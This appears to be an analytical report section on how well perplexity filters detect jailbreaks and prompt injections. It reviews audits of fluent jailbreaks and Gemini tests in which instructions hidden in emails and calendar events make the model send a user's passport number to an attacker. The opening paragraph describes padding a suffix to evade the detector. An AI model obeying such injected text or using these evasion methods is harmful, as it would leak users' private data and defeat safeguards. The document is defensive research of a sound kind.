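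No attacker in these tests tried to evade the detector, though some GCG suffixes were designed to get past Llama Guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect that attackers may try to keep the running total low, and the recursion suggests an easy way to do it. If ten tokens of a suffix each add two units, twenty very predictable tokens that each subtract one unit would bring the total back to zero before the next part of the attack. This padding would make the suffix three times as long and might weaken it, but a GCG-style search could also optimise for a low running total.

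## Why fluent requests pass

A prompt can be unusual because of what it asks for or how the user words it. Token loss depends on both, but usually more on the wording. Odd wording can raise the loss on nearly every token, whereas a new request may differ from a routine one in only a few words.

### A new task in plain words

People often ask an assistant to plan the seating at a wedding. Few can have asked it to seat the guests so that their initials spell out a tune. A user could put either request in ordinary or garbled wording. The scores in this table are invented for illustration:

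| Task | Wording | Prompt | Mean loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary | Please seat my 40 wedding guests so that no two cousins sit together. | 3.0 | 20 |
| New | Ordinary | Please seat my 40 wedding guests so that their initials spell out a tune. | 3.4 | 30 |
| Familiar | Garbled | plz seet my 40 weding gests so no 2 cusins sit togethr | 5.5 | 245 |
| New | Garbled | plz seet my 40 weding gests so there inishals spel out a toon | 5.8 | 330 |

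The example assumes that the plain prompts have about 15 tokens each and that the new task adds 2 nats to three of them. A perplexity threshold of 100 would flag both garbled prompts, including the routine one, but pass the plainly worded new task. If the mean losses of routine requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, lowering the threshold to 30 would catch only about half of new requests like this one and wrongly flag about a fifth of routine ones. Perplexity probably did badly on semantic shift in Arora and colleagues' tests for the same reason.

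A grammatical sentence can still have a high loss if it combines words that rarely occur together. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) gives Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example, though a current model has probably read that particular sentence many times. The wedding request avoids this problem because "initials", "spell" and "tune" are common words that fit together easily.

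Scientific abstracts provide better evidence that perplexity can reflect content. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five open models to score the perplexity of more than two million papers published soon after the models' training cutoffs. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average than other papers. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising also scored higher than those it considered unsurprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which Zhang and Evans take as evidence that the score reflects meaning and not just phrasing.

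For the model with the weakest result, the published test statistic implies that the breakthrough papers scored, on average, only about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest. A different choice of synonyms could shift a paper's score by half a standard deviation, which is almost as much. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, this gap would give an AUROC of about 0.67. Abstracts share a genre and a formal style, which makes differences in content easier to see. Prompts to a general assistant vary far more in wording, which would probably hide a difference of this size.

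Researchers can measure what a prompt asks for separately from how predictable its wording is. In one experiment, *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) tested whether unusual prompts lead a model to more original ideas. It scored prompts by perplexity and by their distance from 10,000 real instructions, using an embedding model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Neither score correlated with the judged originality of the ideas, although each group had only about 15 prompts. The experiment did not test whether the scores can detect new requests, but they could replace the invented numbers in the wedding example.

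### Perplexity and difficulty

Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will handle a request well, which may matter more to an operator than whether the request is new. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, put everyday statements into 24 logical forms and asked models whether a conclusion followed. One question began "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book."

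In one pair of logic questions, a model should conclude that John is reading when told that Jane isn't watching a show, and that Jane is watching a show when told that John isn't reading. The two questions use almost the same words. Mistral's 8x7B model gave the right answer 87.3% of the probability it divided between "yes" and "no" on questions of the first form, but only 2.3% on questions of the second. Wang and Shi found that logical form still predicted performance across the models tested after they controlled for perplexity.

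Perplexity can even be lower for a harder subject. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, found that mathematics usually had lower perplexity than other collections under three models. But by the paper's measure of learning difficulty, mathematics was hard to learn, and the general language tasks, which had the highest perplexity, were the easiest. A perplexity alarm could therefore pass a hard mathematics problem and flag an easy question about a badly typed email.

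### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

Harmful requests can also use ordinary wording. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, tested defences on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts. The researchers gathered them from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and added some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models and applied a perplexity detector at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

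Most of the successes came from one model. The last column of this table is calculated from the published percentages, with 500 records per model:

| Model | Success with no defence | Success with the detector | Successful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% | 260 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% | 6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
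| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A detector that never fires cannot change a model's answers, so something else must have caused the differences between the two success rates. The cause may be variation between runs, but a fall from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 seems large for that.

Another 803 records make the result harder to interpret. The audit describes them as "filtered through the token-ratio heuristic without any above-threshold signal" but does not say whether the system blocked them. If it did, it stopped more than a quarter of the records, and the zero applies to only one part of the filter.

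The detector is also a variant of the usual perplexity filter. It used windows of 10 tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 on a "token ratio" that the audit does not define. These are very unlikely to be thresholds on raw perplexity, because almost any ordinary prompt would exceed 2. The result may not apply directly to Alon and Kamfonas's filter, which the audit was meant to test. But Alon and Kamfonas's own results support the same conclusion, because their classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

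The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would be, because they reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lowest threshold must also score below the other four, and results for the same prompt on different models are not independent. The test is therefore closer to a sample of 100. A detector that catches 3% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 independent prompts. For that chance to be as high with 3,000 independent prompts, the detector could catch only 0.1% of attacks.

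The choice of prompts also made a low detection rate likely. The audit counts a jailbreak as "semantic" only if it is fluent and its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text, so a filter for unusually high perplexity is unlikely to catch it. The audit is still useful because it shows that such prompts are easy to find and that some work on recent models.

### Whether attacks score below harmless text

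The audit also makes the stronger claim that the attacks had lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt, and concludes that no threshold could catch them without rejecting most harmless traffic. The published data do not establish this, because they include neither the attacks' perplexities nor a set of harmless prompts for comparison. The detector's failure to flag the attacks shows only that they scored below its lowest threshold. Testing the claim would require scoring harmless prompts of similar length with the same reference model. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 would then support it.

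The claim is plausible, partly because the jailbreaks were long, which often lowers perplexity. They averaged about 396 tokens, judging by the audit's test of another defence, which deletes part of each prompt. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found an average of 555 tokens in an earlier collection of public jailbreaks, 1.5 times the average for regular prompts. Some public jailbreaks have also been online for years and may be in the reference model's training data, in which case they would score low because they are familiar to the model.

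But if attacks did score lower than harmless prompts, an operator could flag prompts with low perplexity instead. NVIDIA's check for long text with low perplexity already does something similar, although it catches fewer than a third of jailbreaks. Perplexity would therefore be more useful if attacks always scored lower than harmless prompts than if the two groups' scores overlapped completely.

### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

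Shi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested the same kind of filter on readable and unreadable attacks. Each attack hid instructions in an email to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. One program, Beam Search, produces strings of unrelated tokens, while two others, Actor Critic and TAP, write in natural language. The table also shows results for self-reflection, in which Gemini itself checks the material for an injected instruction. The first three rows show the share of attacks detected.

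| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, perplexity | Gemini 1.5 Flash, self-reflection | Gemini 1.5 Pro, perplexity | Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 68.6% | 68.75% | 100% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 65.1% | 0% | 100% |
| TAP | 0% | 88.4% | 0% | 98.7% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

The filter detected most of the unreadable attacks and none of the readable ones. Self-reflection detected both kinds at similar false-positive rates, so the readable attacks could be recognised. The exact percentages may be imprecise, because a detection rate of 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, which suggests a small sample. The harmless emails were spam, which often contains odd spellings and web addresses, so a threshold set on ordinary correspondence might be lower and catch more of the unreadable attacks.

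Later tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and hid the instructions in a calendar event. Shi and colleagues again set the filter to a false-positive rate of 1%. They measured how often the best text from each program extracted the passport number without being flagged:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
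| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Beam Search still succeeded 97.8% of the time, which is surprising because the filter is designed to catch the strings it produces. This is probably because the table shows only the best result from several texts. An attacker who can try several strings needs only one that works and gets past the filter. If a filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each of ten strings, it has less than a 6% chance of catching them all.

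Attackers who know about a perplexity filter can lower a prompt's overall perplexity below that of ordinary prompts, as Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan showed in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024).

### The case for the filter as one layer

An operator might still want to run the filter because it takes little compute. Self-reflection needs another call to the model, and SmoothLLM, another defence in the August 2026 audit, generates ten answers to each prompt. SmoothLLM's extra computation brought no benefit in the audit, where the average success rate of jailbreaks was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% with no defence.

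Other defences also need little computation. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared guardrails ranging from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to systems built on large language models. It concludes that simple classifiers can compete with the larger systems while using a fraction of the computation, provided that the available benchmarks represent real attacks well. A classifier trained on example jailbreaks could also learn to recognise some fluent ones, which a perplexity threshold cannot do.

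The filter's computing requirements also don't reflect the harm to users whose prompts it wrongly blocks. According to *SoK*, evaluations of guardrails often overlook both. Some newer work measures them, including *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a different guardrail. It compares delay, memory use and false-positive rates, and still includes the perplexity filter among its baselines.

The claim that a filter removes one class of attack is mostly right for gibberish suffixes that people copy unchanged, if the operator sets the threshold well. The Gemini 2.0 results suggest that the claim is too strong when attackers can make many attempts. The value of removing copied suffixes also depends on how common they are in real traffic, and there seem to be no public figures on that. Fluent jailbreaks may well be more common, because copying one from a web forum takes no technical skill.

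There is less support for the claim that a filter raises an attacker's costs. Shi and colleagues report how many queries each program made to Gemini 2.0 before finding its best text:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 16,740 | 6,120 |
| Beam Search | 125,188 | 50,075 |
| TAP | 4,320 | 1,080 |

The adapted attacks used fewer queries, but their best texts also succeeded less often, so this does not prove that the filter made attacking easier. A fair test would compare the number of queries needed to reach the same success rate. The TAP texts that were not adapted to the filter still worked 99.8% of the time, so an attacker had little reason to adapt them. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful text against the undefended model cost less than $10 to produce. Even a tenfold increase would deter few serious attackers, although the filter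 might stop someone who pastes in a published suffix and gives up when it fails.

Using the filter to decide which prompts receive a closer check is reasonable only if unflagged prompts are checked as well. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts contain a gibberish suffix and the rest are fluent. The filter flags only those 50, and a second check, based on meaning, catches 90% of the harmful prompts it receives. The second check catches 45 of the 1,000 if it receives only flagged prompts, compared with 900 if it receives them all. The filter can still save money by limiting an additional, more expensive check to flagged prompts, as long as the others receive a basic check of their meaning.

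Checks based on an input's meaning also have weaknesses. *Do Anything Now* found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary role-play requests, which makes the two hard to separate. In the Gemini 1.5 tests, a classifier for detecting injected instructions wrongly flagged 82.1% of harmless emails with Flash and 31.1% with Pro. In the August 2026 audit, a monitor that scored conversations for harmful intent after every turn caught only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15.1% of the other conversations. The attackers had spread each request over four turns, so a single message often looked harmless.

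The most effective check in the Gemini 2.0 tests compared the action Gemini was about to take with what the user had asked for, without reading the suspicious text. For example, a request to summarise a meeting invitation gives no reason to write a passport number into the calendar. With this check in place, no program's best text succeeded more than 3% of the time, even after adaptation. The check is weaker when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, as when a user asks Gemini to forward some emails and the hidden instruction changes the recipient. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the check blocks legitimate actions.
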